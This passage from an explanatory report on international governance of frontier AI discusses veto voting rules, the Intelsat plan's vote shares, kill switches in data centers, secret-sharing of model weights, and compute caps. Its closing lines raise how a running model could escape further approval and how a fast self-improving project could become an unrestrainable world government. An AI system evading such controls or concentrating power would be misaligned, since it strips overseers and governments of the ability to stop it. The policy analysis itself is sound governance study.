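Stopping a project in another country would be harder still. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman has proposed an international forum modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that enforcement is unresolved. The agency's inspectors can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but they cannot shut down a reactor themselves.

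### Shared control with vetoes

Vetoes would make a merged project's pace depend on several people instead of one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied countries and companies, and predicts that a project with several decision-makers would be safer and harder to misuse.

How well this works depends on the voting rule. Consider a board of five people, each with a 30 percent chance of wanting to stop a dangerous training run, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If stopping it takes three votes, the chance is 16 percent. In practice the members would hear the same briefings and often make the same mistakes, so giving each member a veto would help less than in this example. It would also let one member block a safe and useful system, or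 demand favors for allowing it.

The Intelsat plan would limit the pace of development less than it appears to. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other founding members 15 percent between them, with the rest going to other countries and investors. Releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a release. But the draft treaty does not list starting or pausing a training run among the major decisions. The United States could therefore set the speed of training by itself, except where limited by the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote.

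Forethought adds two technical safeguards. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The kill switches would give each country a veto over training too. Forethought concedes that the US government might not accept this, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A country with 5 percent of the chips could then slow the project slightly but not stop it.

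The other safeguard divides the key to the encrypted model weights among the founders, possibly using Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose six of the nine countries must agree to unlock the weights. The project picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each country one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five give no information about the key. This protects weights in storage, but once a model is running, whoever controls the computers may be able to keep it running without further approval.

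Some plans would impose limits first and create the joint project afterwards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents a global project as one possible condition for relaxing an agreement that already restricts everyone. Signatories could keep restricting the project, and developers outside it would stay under the original limits. *Taking control* (2023) similarly proposed a multinational consortium that would run the world's only AGI project while a global cap on computing power restricted everyone else. The consortium would go ahead with new systems only after world leaders and AI experts had judged them safe.

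A director appointed on these terms would start with limits in place and would need other people's consent to loosen them. But governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now, and the limits would have to hold even if the project succeeded. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and the countries meant to restrain it would no longer be able to.
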